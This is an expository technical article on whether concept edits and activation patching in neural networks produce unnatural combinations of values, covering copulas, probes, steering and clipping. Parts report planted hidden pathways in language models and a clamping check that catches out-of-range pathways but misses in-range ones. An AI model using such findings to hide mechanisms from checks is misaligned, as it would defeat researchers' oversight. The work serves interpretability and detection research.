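# Marginal and joint plausibility of edited activations, and which realism scores can tell them apart

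## Plausible values and plausible combinations

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. A language model has one activation per layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so identifying an activation requires both a layer and a token position, which together are called the site. A natural activation is one that the network produces on a real input without intervention.

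Researchers often overwrite the activation at one site, let the remaining layers run as usual and look at how the output changes. A concept edit is an overwrite meant to make the activation express chosen values of some human concept, such as "fierce" instead of "timid" or Thursday instead of Monday. Some people make these edits to correct or steer a network's output. Others want to find out which concepts the network relies on, and for them it matters a lot whether the network could have produced the edited activation by itself. If it couldn't, its response to the edit may have little to do with how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that experiments of this kind depend on the edited states being realistic, and that researchers often don't test whether they are.

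A realism score is meant to measure how far an edited activation, or a batch of them, is from natural ones. Such scores are tricky to interpret because an activation can be unnatural even when every number in it is ordinary and only the combination is new. In other cases, a single number in the vector has a value the network never produces. That would not be surprising in the experiments Grant and colleagues mention, which multiply feature values by up to 15.

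### A concept edit, step by step

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a recipe for concept edits that works on any trained network. Their introductory example is a photograph of a grizzly bear that an image classifier takes for an otter. A user looks at what the network has registered about concepts such as "fierce" and "timid", corrects a few of them by hand, and the classifier's answer changes to grizzly bear. The recipe has three steps:

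1. Train a probe. A probe, written q, is a small model that predicts concept values from an activation z. Training it takes a modest set of inputs with concept labels, and the network itself stays as it was. The probe's output for one concept is a probe reading.
2. Edit the activation. The user chooses target concept values c′. An optimiser then looks for a new activation z′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

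   λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

Here L is the probe's prediction loss, which is small when the readings of z′ agree with the targets. The second term, d, is the distance between the new activation and the old one, Euclidean by default. The positive number λ sets the trade-off between matching the targets and staying close to the old activation.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ and take the new output.

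A stricter form of step 2 selects the nearest z′ whose readings equal c′ exactly. Laguna and colleagues start from that form but use the weighted sum in practice.

Neither the loss nor the distance term takes the distribution of natural activations into account. The loss depends on z′ only through the probe's output, and a probe can give the desired output on a vector the network would never produce. The distance depends on a single natural activation, the one the edit started from. This offers some protection, since a tiny edit stays close to a real activation, but Euclidean distance treats all directions the same, whether or not natural activations vary along them.

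Laguna and colleagues examine this in an appendix, where they plot original and edited activations from a synthetic dataset along two principal components, the two directions in which the plotted activations vary most. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stay within the cloud of originals, and at λ = 0.4 many fall outside it. They advise tuning λ if plausibility matters. Their main experiments use λ = 0.8, which they chose as an average case without tuning. They also find that a larger λ makes edits more effective at improving the network's predictions, so there is a trade-off between effectiveness and plausibility. The plot doesn't show whether the edited activations stay close to the originals in the remaining directions.

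### Marginal and joint plausibility

Judging whether an edited activation looks natural requires comparing it with a sample of natural activations, called a reference set.

The marginal distribution of one coordinate describes how its values spread out across the activations in that set, ignoring all other coordinates. The coordinate's range is the interval from its smallest to its largest value. The joint distribution describes how the whole vectors spread out, including which values occur together. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its points can fall. These notions also apply to probe readings, with one reading per concept in place of one number per coordinate.

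An activation is marginally plausible if each of its coordinates or probe readings, taken alone, has a value common in the reference set. It is jointly plausible if these values occur together in natural activations. An activation is jointly implausible if it is marginally plausible but not jointly plausible.

If each coordinate can take any value in its own marginal support, independently of the rest, the possible vectors fill a box, the Cartesian product of the marginal supports. The joint support always lies inside this box but may occupy very little of it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies an extreme case from statistics, in which every training example has only one active variable, as in trials that test each drug alone. The data then lie along the axes, and the rest of the box consists of drug combinations nobody has tried, at doses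 that have each been tested alone. Šola and colleagues report that standard neural networks struggle to predict the response in that region. Their method can recover it, but the proof needs assumptions about the form of the response. A researcher who has observed a network only on natural activations faces a similar problem in predicting how it treats a new combination.

Concept labels show how few of the possible combinations of values may occur in a dataset. The animal photographs in the experiments by Laguna and colleagues cover 50 species and are labeled with 85 yes-or-no attributes. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so at most 50 combinations occur, while a user editing the attributes could request any of 2⁸⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Setting "fierce" to yes is plausible on its own, and so is setting "timid" to yes, but checking each attribute separately can't show whether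 any animal in the data has both.

Ecologists face the same problem when they fit a model of a species' habitat in one region and apply it in another. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* uses the terms "univariate" or "strict" extrapolation when a single climate variable leaves its earlier range, and "multivariate" or "combinational" extrapolation when every variable stays in range but the combination is new. The problem also arises in laboratory medicine, where the usual reference interval for a test covers 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the healthy mean. A patient can be inside the interval on two related tests and still have a pair of results that healthy people don't have, which is why *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* also considers intervals that use the correlations between tests.

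### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, which are jointly Gaussian across natural inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The natural activations then form a narrow elliptical cloud along the diagonal z₁ = z₂. We can compare two points, (2, 2) and (2, −2).

| Point | Natural z₁ values at least this far from 0 | Natural z₂ values at least this far from 0 | Where 95% of natural z₂ values lie when z₁ = 2 | Resembles the data? |
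|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1.3 to 2.5 | Yes |
| (2, −2) | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1.3 to 2.5 | No |

A strict laboratory would flag a value of 2, which is just beyond 1.96, but it would flag both (2, 2) and (2, −2) for the same reason. Loosening the limits doesn't help, because (−2, −2) is exactly as natural as (2, 2). Any rule that checks coordinates separately and accepts both of these natural points accepts 2 for z₁ and −2 for z₂, so it must also accept (2, −2).

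A concept edit can easily end up there. If the probe's reading is z₁ and the user asks for a reading of 2, the nearest activation to (−2, −2) that satisfies the request is (2, −2). The distance term does not prevent this, even for smaller moves. The points (2, 2) and (2, 0) are equally far from (1, 1), but only (2, 2) lies in the cigar.

In a real network, the natural activations can have a more complicated shape than a cigar. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each of the seven answers and found the averages arranged in order around a loop. People often edit such an activation by adding a vector that points from one day to another, which moves it along a straight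 line through the inside of the loop. Halfway along, each coordinate lies between its values at the two ends, so no coordinate is out of range. Yet as the activation moves along the line, the model's output probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours instead of passing through the days in between.

The loop also shows that correlation is only one kind of dependence. If points are spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, their two coordinates have zero correlation. The coordinates still constrain each other tightly, because when one is 0 the other must be plus or minus the radius. Each coordinate is 0 somewhere on the circle, but they are never both 0, as they are at the centre.

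A natural region of almost any shape allows such points. Grant and colleagues consider edits that take some coordinates from one natural activation and the rest from another. They prove that enough of these swaps will produce a point outside the region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Knowing the permitted values of each coordinate is enough to know the permitted combinations only when the region is a box of this kind.

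### The part of the density that concerns combinations

Support only separates possible points from impossible ones. A finer description uses the density p(z), which is high where natural activations are common and low where they are rare. The logarithm of the density splits into a part about single values and a part about their combination:

log p(z) = Σ log pᵢ(zᵢ) + log c(F₁(z₁), …, F_d(z_d))

In this formula, d is the number of coordinates (not the distance from the edit procedure), and zᵢ is the value of coordinate i. The marginal density of that coordinate is pᵢ, so the sum adds up how common each value is by itself. Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function, so Fᵢ(zᵢ) is the share of natural activations whose coordinate i is at or below zᵢ. This gives each value a rank from 0 to 1. In the example, a value of 2 has rank 0.977 and a value of −2 has rank 0.023. The copula density, c,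 describes how often these ranks occur together.

The formula follows from Sklar's theorem, a basic result about joint distributions. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (Pearson, Zanello and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem and its conditions. The copula is unique when the marginal distributions are continuous, and the formula also requires the densities to exist. Activations don't always meet these conditions. Some layers output exactly zero for many inputs, which puts a jump in the marginal distribution, and activations that lay exactly on a curve would have no joint density. In such cases the formula can't be computed directly, but it is still a guide to what a score should measure.

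The last part, log c, is the dependence term. Here c is the joint density divided by the product of the marginal densities, so it measures how many times more common a combination is than it would be if the coordinates had the same marginal distributions but were independent. Under independence, c equals 1 everywhere and the dependence term is 0. The term is positive for combinations that are more common in natural activations than independence would predict, and negative for those that are less common. When coordinates depend on each other, the term is positive on average over natural activations, so a value of 0 can already be low for the network in question and is not a universal cut-off.

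In the two-coordinate example, the marginal terms have the same sum for (2, 2) and (2, −2) because a bell curve is equally high at 2 and −2. The log densities of the two points therefore differ only in the dependence term, the one relevant to joint implausibility.

How much of an activation's oddity counts toward this term depends on which quantities we measure. In the example, the coordinates of natural activations rarely differ by more than 1, while those of (2, −2) differ by 4. Someone who measured z₁ − z₂ directly would see a single abnormal value. So an activation is jointly implausible only relative to a chosen list of coordinates or probe readings. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, and usually nobody knows in advance which differences or other mixtures belong on the list.

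Statisticians who study outlier detection have used the same split to create test cases. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, estimate each variable's distribution and the copula from real data. They then keep the individual distributions, replace the copula with complete independence, and draw new points, which they call dependency outliers. The label refers to how the points are generated, and not every point is unusual, since one will occasionally land on an ordinary combination by chance. The paper's printed density formula mistakenly has the inverse functions Fᵢ⁻¹ in place of Fᵢ. The copula density takes ranks as inputs, and Fᵢ turns a value into a rank. Pearson and colleagues print the formula correctly.

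A realism score may respond to the marginal terms alone, to the dependence term, or to a mixture in which a good result on one hides a bad result on the other. Someone judging a concept edit needs to know which scores respond to the dependence term. The simplest test is whether a score differs between (2, −2) and (2, 2).

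## Which edits create combinations the network never saw

The way an edit works often indicates how likely it is to produce an unnatural combination, even without computing a score. In the table below, a range check is any check that compares each coordinate or probe reading separately with its values in the reference set.

| Edit | Can a range check flag the result? | How the combination can go wrong |
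|---|---|---|
| Copying coordinates from another activation | Not on the coordinates, if both activations are in the reference set | The copied values may not fit the coordinates that stayed |
| Adding a mean-difference vector | Sometimes | The two groups may differ in shape as well as position |
| Moving along a probe's gradient | Sometimes, mostly for large steps | Quantities that normally change with the concept stay where they were |
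| Setting several concepts at once | Not if each value is a usual one | The chosen values may never occur together |
| Clipping values to a range | Not on the clipped quantities | The rest of the activation doesn't adjust |

### Copying coordinates

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a target, and copies part of the source activation into the target activation. Copying the whole vector is the least disruptive version, because the result at that site is a natural activation, though it may not fit the activations at other token positions. Copying only some of the coordinates is riskier. A theorem establishes exactly when this is safe, and the earlier result about boxes by Grant and colleagues follows from it.

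A set of activations is patch-closed if copying any coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of the set. The projection of the set onto a coordinate is the set of values that coordinate takes among its members. The product of the projections contains every vector whose value at each coordinate is in that coordinate's projection. The theorem is that a set is patch-closed exactly when it equals the product of its projections.

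One direction is immediate. If the set contains every vector in the product, it contains every patched vector, because patching only ever uses values from the projections. For the other direction, suppose the set is patch-closed and choose any vector t in the product. We can build t without leaving the set:

1. For each coordinate, find a member of the set that has t's value there. One must exist, because the value comes from the projection.
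2. Start with the member that matches t in the first coordinate. Copy into it the second coordinate of the member that matches t there. The result agrees with t in two coordinates, and it is still in the set.
3. Continue through the remaining coordinates. The last copy produces t itself, so t is in the set.

(The printed proof has the two activations in the wrong order in its patching formula, but the argument works as described here.)

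A box with sides parallel to the axes is a product of this kind. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be such a box. Sets with gaps can also qualify, such as the four corners of a square. Each step of the proof copies a single coordinate, so if the natural activations don't form a product, there are two of them where copying just one coordinate from one to the other gives an unnatural result.

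In the simplest example, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. In the worst case, patching combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). This gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or 41% farther out than the edge. If the points are spread evenly over the disc and we pair them at random, about 9% of the patched points fall outside it.

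Strong dependence between coordinates makes this much more common. In the two-coordinate example, where z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.95, they differ by more than 1 in only 0.16% of natural activations. If we replace z₂ with its value from another randomly chosen activation, the correlation disappears and they differ by more than 1 in 48% of cases.

A range check on the coordinates can't detect any of this. Each value in the patched activation comes from the same coordinate of one of two natural activations, so it is always in range if the reference set includes both. Probe readings can still fall outside their range in the reference set, because a probe combines several coordinates.

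Grant and colleagues also give an example in which copying a coordinate leads to a wrong conclusion. A layer computes an output y from four coordinates with weights (1, −1, ½, ½), and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. In every natural activation the first two coordinates are equal, so their contributions cancel and the decision depends only on the other two.

The target activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1 − 1 + ½ + ½ = 1. The source is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = 3 − 3 − ½ − ½ = −1. Copying the source's second coordinate into the target gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. The sign now matches the source's, so a researcher might well conclude that the second coordinate determines the decision. Each of the four values has occurred at its coordinate in a natural activation, so only the difference between the first two coordinates marks the edited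 activation as unnatural.

Grant and colleagues consider this kind of cancellation unlikely in practice, because it requires two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other. It could still happen if the layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) extends copying by applying a learned linear map to the activations, swapping some of the transformed coordinates and mapping the result back. This can push the original coordinates out of range even though the transformed ones stay in range. Suppose the natural activations fill a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Copying the original coordinates never leaves the square. But if we take the sum of the coordinates from (1, 1) and their difference from (1, −1), we get (2, 0), which is outside it. Whether a set is patch-closed therefore depends on the axes along which we copy.

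DAS learns its map by gradient descent so that the network gives the intended output after the swap. Its standard objective doesn't reward natural combinations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways are inactive on all the benchmark's prompts but can affect the output after an edit. Some pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with those pathways, 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task depended mostly on them. DAS relied less often on pathways that kept every neuron in range and made only the combination unnatural. The share for these was 6–25% on the pronoun task and up to 38% on a grammar task.

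### Adding a mean-difference vector

People often make activations from one group resemble those of another by adding the difference between the two group means to each activation in the first group. This moves every activation by the same amount, so the group keeps its shape, including its correlations. If the second group has the same shape, the shifted activations will be distributed like the second group's.

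The two groups' distributions often differ in shape, so a constant shift can overshoot or undershoot. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) found that activations of the language model Gemma2-2B had different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. Instead of a constant shift, they give each coordinate its own map, which ideally turns the coordinate's distribution in the first group into its distribution in the second. In practice, they fit a straight line to a few hundred sorted values from each group.

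Applying an increasing map to each coordinate separately corrects the marginal distributions but not the combinations. Increasing maps preserve ranks, and the copula depends only on ranks, so the edited activations keep the copula of their original group. Suppose two coordinates rise together in toxic sentences and move in opposite directions in non-toxic ones. After the edit, each coordinate has the distribution of the non-toxic group, but the two still rise together. Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions to future work.

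Their method also has an option to edit a coordinate only if its value lies in the range of the source samples. This avoids applying the map where they had no data to fit it. However, a coordinate outside that range keeps its old value while the edited coordinates change, which can also create a new combination.

It is not clear how much the marginal correction affects the outcome. On Gemma2-2B, the coordinate-wise maps reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5, and a plain mean shift by a factor of 7.7.

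A mean shift can cause both marginal and joint departures, as a toy example from Grant and colleagues shows. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference from B to A is (½, ½, 0, −½). Adding it to the class B activations gives (½, ½, 1, −½) and (½, ½, 1, ½). A range check flags the first because its fourth coordinate is lower than any natural value. The second is within every coordinate's range but matches neither class A activation.

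People also vary the strength of the shift, and a partial shift can fail even if the full shift works, as we saw with the loop of weekdays studied by Wurgaft and colleagues. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model whose next-token predictions form a normal distribution over numbers. Moving activations halfway from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 centred the predictions on 500, as intended, but made their variance too large. Moving along the curve through the intermediate activations kept the predictions close to the right shape.

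### Moving along a probe's gradient

The gradient of a linear probe is its weight vector w at every activation. Adding a multiple of w is the shortest way to change the probe's reading, and the procedure of Laguna and colleagues moves the activation in this direction when it uses a linear probe for one concept. Natural activations usually move in a different direction when the reading changes. If they are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, their average moves along Σw as the reading rises.

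In the narrow cloud, a probe that reads z₁ has w = (1, 0), while Σw = (1, 0.95). Natural activations whose z₁ is one unit higher also have a z₂ that is 0.95 higher on average, but the gradient edit doesn't change z₂. The directions of w and Σw are the same only if w is an eigenvector of Σ, as it would be if the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

When an activation has thousands of coordinates, an edit may barely move each one. A step of length 16 along the probe's direction, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, changes each by only 0.25. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, that change is hard to notice in any one of them, but the probe reading moves by 16 standard deviations. It therefore makes sense to include the probe reading in any range check. A smaller step can keep that reading in range too, and then only its combination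 with the rest of the activation is unusual.

Some researchers check these edits by comparing the new activation with the one it replaced. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) does this for a network that plans routes through 100 cities. At the strongest setting, the edited activations were 16% longer than the originals and had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with them. The change was about half as long as the original activation. Like Euclidean distance, these measures don't account for how much natural activations vary in the direction of the edit.

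### Setting several concepts at once

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied networks in which one layer has a unit for each concept and the final predictor receives only that layer's values. A user can edit the concepts directly, without a separate probe. Their bird classifier has 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is red. In two of the three versions they trained, the final predictor receives logits, which are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. Because 0 and 1 don't mean "no" and "yes" on the logit scale, they set an edited logit to its 5th percentile in the training data for "no" and its 95th for "yes".

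This rule keeps each edited reading inside its usual range, but each percentile comes from one concept alone, so the rule does nothing to keep the combination natural. Suppose two logits are distributed like z₁ and z₂ in the narrow cloud. Setting one to "yes" and the other to "no" gives 1.64 and −1.64, a difference more than ten times its natural standard deviation.

As with the animal photographs, each bird species has a single set of labels, so the 200 species produce at most 200 combinations. The experiments by Koh and colleagues somewhat reduce the risk of unseen combinations, because the simulated user always supplies the bird's true attributes. The user also sets related attributes together, so all the wing-colour attributes agree. Once the user has corrected every attribute, the full set matches a real species, but until then the corrected attributes are combined with uncorrected ones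 that may describe a different bird.

Koh and colleagues call the percentile rule "ad-hoc" and suspect that it partly explains why edits were less effective in the two versions that used it. They trained another version whose final predictor receives probabilities. Edits were more effective in that version, although its error rate without edits was higher (22.4% against 19.9%). This result fits their suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the individual values or their combination caused the problem.

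One remedy is to adjust the concepts that the user didn't set. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a covariance matrix Σ to an existing concept bottleneck model. When a user sets a group S of logits to new values η′, the remaining logits get a new mean:

μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

Here μ contains the logits the model originally predicted, and the subscripts on Σ select the covariances between the two groups or within S. In the two-coordinate example, setting z₁ to 2 moves z₂ to 1.9, as we would want.

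The formula accepts whatever values the user chose, even if they conflict. Suppose the user sets z₁ to 2 and z₂ to −2, and a third concept, also with mean 0 and variance 1, has correlations of 0.5 with z₁ and 0.4 with z₂. The formula moves the third concept to 4, which a range check would flag. If the third concept were equally correlated with both, it wouldn't move, and every reading would stay in range.

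Hoffmann and colleagues also try a strategy that keeps the chosen logits inside a joint confidence region that accounts for their correlations. The region is centred on the model's prediction for the current image, so it mainly limits how far the user can move from that prediction. No strategy was best in all their tests, which measured accuracy and not realism.

Combined edits can also work well. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026; not the Liu and Chen who planted hidden pathways) trained a recurrent network to simulate two colliding objects. They learned an editing rule from examples that changed one component of an object's velocity, and the rule still worked when they changed both components at once, within the range of changes they tested. Networks trained on a wider range of altered trajectories predicted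 two-component changes more accurately. In those networks, the effects of the two changes on the hidden state were also closer to additive, so the sum of two separate edits was closer to the state that the combined change would naturally produce.

### Clipping values to a range

Clipping each coordinate to its natural range makes an edited activation marginally plausible, but not necessarily jointly plausible. With limits of −2 and 2, for example, it leaves (2, −2) unchanged. Clipping can also hide a problem by turning (5, −3), which a range check would flag, into (2, −2), which the check would accept. It is therefore better to run the range check before clipping.

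Clipping can even make a natural activation unnatural. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes activation capping, which constrains a language model's activity along one direction to stop it from drifting away from its assistant persona. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the formula. For an activation h, a direction v of length 1 and a limit τ, the reading is p = v · h, and the edit is

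h ← h − max(0, p − τ) v

Capping replaces the reading p along v with the smaller of p and τ and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Activations below the limit stay the same, so capping changes fewer of them than adding a constant vector would. But capping z₁ at 0 in the narrow cloud moves the natural activation (2, 2) to (0, 2), although 95% of natural z₂ values lie between −0.6 and 0.6 when z₁ is 0. A floor, which raises readings that are too low, can also produce unlikely combinations like this.

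Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that provide a direct test of clipping. One type acts on 128 neurons at once and clips each to its natural range, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. It could still change the model's decisions, but they had to make it ten times stronger to offset the clipping. To find edits that had succeeded only because of a planted pathway, they clamped all the later neurons they monitored to their natural ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. With a fixed threshold, this caught 80–94% of such edits when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when it kept them in range.

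### How often edits leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from the natural distribution. The methods were mean-difference patching, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features and then rebuilds it. They changed no concept during reconstruction, so any departure came from the rebuilding alone. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

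| Method | Model | Layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25 | 2,000 activations |
| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters | The one used in the original Boundless DAS study | 1,000 activations |

Grant and colleagues compared the edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, since some departures from natural activations don't affect the conclusions a researcher draws.

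These measurements don't separate marginal departures from joint ones. Suppose we keep the distribution of each coordinate in the narrow cloud but make the two coordinates independent. The earth mover's distance from the original cloud, computed with squared lengths, is then 0.87. Sliding the whole cloud 0.87 to the right gives the same distance but leaves the dependence between the coordinates unchanged. Grant and colleagues report seven other measures in an appendix, but those also work on whole vectors rather than on each coordinate separately.

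Liu and Chen provide some evidence about the marginal kind. They applied full patches, mean-difference vectors and DAS to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, this time without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successful edits relied heavily on later neurons being outside their natural ranges. The exception was DAS when they barred it from using the main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task relied on such neurons when they excluded one or four of those directions. They used the same clamping test that missed nearly all the planted in-range pathways, so it remains unknown how often ordinary edits rely on unnatural combinations.

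## Choosing the natural activations to compare with, and setting a threshold

Whether an edited activation counts as unnatural depends on which natural activations we compare it with and how large a difference we allow. A stricter test, requiring that some input produce exactly this activation, would avoid both choices, but almost no edited activation in a language model would pass it.

### Why exact matches don't help

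In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts give different activations at their last token with probability one over the random parameters from which training starts. This remains true after a finite number of gradient-descent steps. The proof requires the network's components to be real-analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point. This allows the activation function GELU but excludes ReLU, which has a kink. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

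*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends this result to steering, which adds the same vector to the activation at every token position. If the vector is random, the steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation. The same is true of a mean-difference vector if each of the two groups contains at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no position has the same token throughout a group. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activation match another prompt's at one position, but the two sequences of activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

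The proofs use the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation of another prompt. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the parameters where the distance is positive therefore proves that it is positive with probability one for randomly initialised parameters. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all of them at once.

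Chat models don't strictly meet the condition about tokens, since their templates start every prompt with the same tokens. The proof uses that condition only to rule out an unlikely coincidence, so the result probably still holds. The theory also doesn't cover quantised models, which store rounded numbers.

Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three small chat models with a search that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for every steered activation. A 4-bit version of one model gave similar results. The closest token was usually the one in the original prompt, and running the model on the closest tokens gave the unsteered behaviour.

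The theorem doesn't depend on how strong the steering is. An exact-match test would reject both a steering vector that turns the output into gibberish and one shrunk to a millionth of its length, which would hardly change the output. It would also reject new natural activations, because a new prompt almost surely matches nothing in a stored reference set. The test therefore can't separate steered activations from natural ones, so we need a graded score that measures closeness. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

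### Which inputs to include

The simplest reference set pools activations from all kinds of inputs. The alternative is to include only activations from inputs that have the concept values the edit was meant to produce. Grant and colleagues take the second approach when they define divergence. They count an edited activation as divergent if it is outside the support of the intended class, even if it is within the support of another class.

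Suppose, for example, that the activations of class A are centred on (0, 0) and those of class B on (2, 4). In both classes, the two coordinates are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe reads the first coordinate, z₁. To move the activation (0, 0) into class B, a user asks for a reading of 2, the class B average. The nearest activation with that reading is (2, 0).

With a pooled reference set, (2, 0) looks plausible. About 13.5% of class A activations are at least as far from their centre, so it has many natural neighbours. But if the classes are equally common, about 400 of these neighbours come from class A for every one from class B. Only about 1 in 3,000 class B activations is as far from the class B centre as (2, 0), because its second coordinate is four standard deviations below the class B mean. If the reference set contained only class B, even a range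 check would flag that coordinate.

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations also compare changed inputs with real examples from the target class. They change an input, such as a loan application, until a classifier gives a different answer, then ask whether the changed input is plausible. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) proposes finding the nearest real example in the target class and checking whether the changed input is about as far from it as that example is from its own nearest neighbour. The nearest example could be an outlier, so *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) averages the distance over many examples from the class. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) compares batches of changed inputs with samples from the target class.

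A narrower reference set leaves less data, and an edit that sets several concepts may have few natural counterparts, or none. One solution is to write new inputs, as Grant and colleagues did when they studied Boundless DAS. Their dataset had few natural activations with the required values, so for each edit they generated a token sequence that would produce such an activation. If no input can have the chosen values, only the pooled comparison is possible, and it can show only that the edited activation is close to some natural activation.

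The reference activations should also come from the same layer as the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. A distance limit chosen at one layer may be far too loose or too strict at another.

Token position matters too. Some models, particularly Llama models, use the first token as an attention sink, where attention heads can put weight they don't need elsewhere. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note that a token left without any context can acquire a massive norm, and they keep the usual first token to avoid this. A few such activations in a reference set would widen the ranges of many coordinates. Finlayson and colleagues sampled random positions from random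 documents, which is sensible for studying activations in general. For an edit at the last token of a user's message, natural activations from that position are a better comparison.

It also helps to take activations from many documents. Tokens in one document share a topic and a style, so 2,000 activations from 20 documents vary much less than 2,000 that each come from a different document.

### Missing combinations and impossible ones

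A combination can be absent from the reference set because the network never produces it or because the sample is too small. Statisticians who work with survey data call the first case a structural zero and the second a sampling zero. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) explains both terms. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) lists a child under 5 with a doctorate as a structural zero.

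*Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) shows how common sampling zeros can be. Its travel surveys describe 1,066,319 South Koreans by 13 attributes, such as age group, income and commuting mode. A random 5% sample contained only 11.67% of the attribute combinations in the full data, but these were the more common ones and covered 56.35% of the people. A rule that flagged every combination missing from the sample would therefore flag about 44% of the people in the surveys. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022) reports almost identical shares for the same data.

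A model can predict which missing combinations are possible, but some predictions will be wrong. Tang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the 5% sample and used it to generate as many people as the full data contained. The generated combinations covered 83.8% of the real people, up from 56.35%. However, 18.9% of the generated people had combinations that nobody in the full data had. Some of those combinations may be possible, since the surveys cover only a sample of the country.

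If a combination of concepts is absent from 2,000 independent natural activations, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.15% of natural activations, or 1 in 670. That isn't very rare for a language model, which may process thousands of tokens in one conversation. To call the combination impossible, we need another reason, such as what the concepts mean or how the layer computes its output.

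### Which variables to score

Whether an activation looks unnatural depends on which variables we check, as we saw with (2, −2) in the narrow cloud. The table below adds the cloud's principal components.

| Variables checked | Values for (2, −2) | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The two coordinates | 2 and −2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both principal components | 0 and 2.83 | 0 and 12.6 |
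| First principal component only | 0 | 0 |

The second principal component is proportional to z₁ − z₂, so checking each component separately is enough to detect that (2, −2) is unusual. But people often keep only the components with the most variance. Here the first component accounts for 97.5% of the variance, and if we keep only that one, (2, −2) looks average. Unusual combinations often lie in directions where natural activations barely vary, so dropping the lowest-variance components can make them undetectable.

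Principal components aren't always better than the original coordinates. In the earlier example of swapping sums and differences in a square, the problem showed up only in the original coordinates. And no choice of axes puts the centre of a circle out of range.

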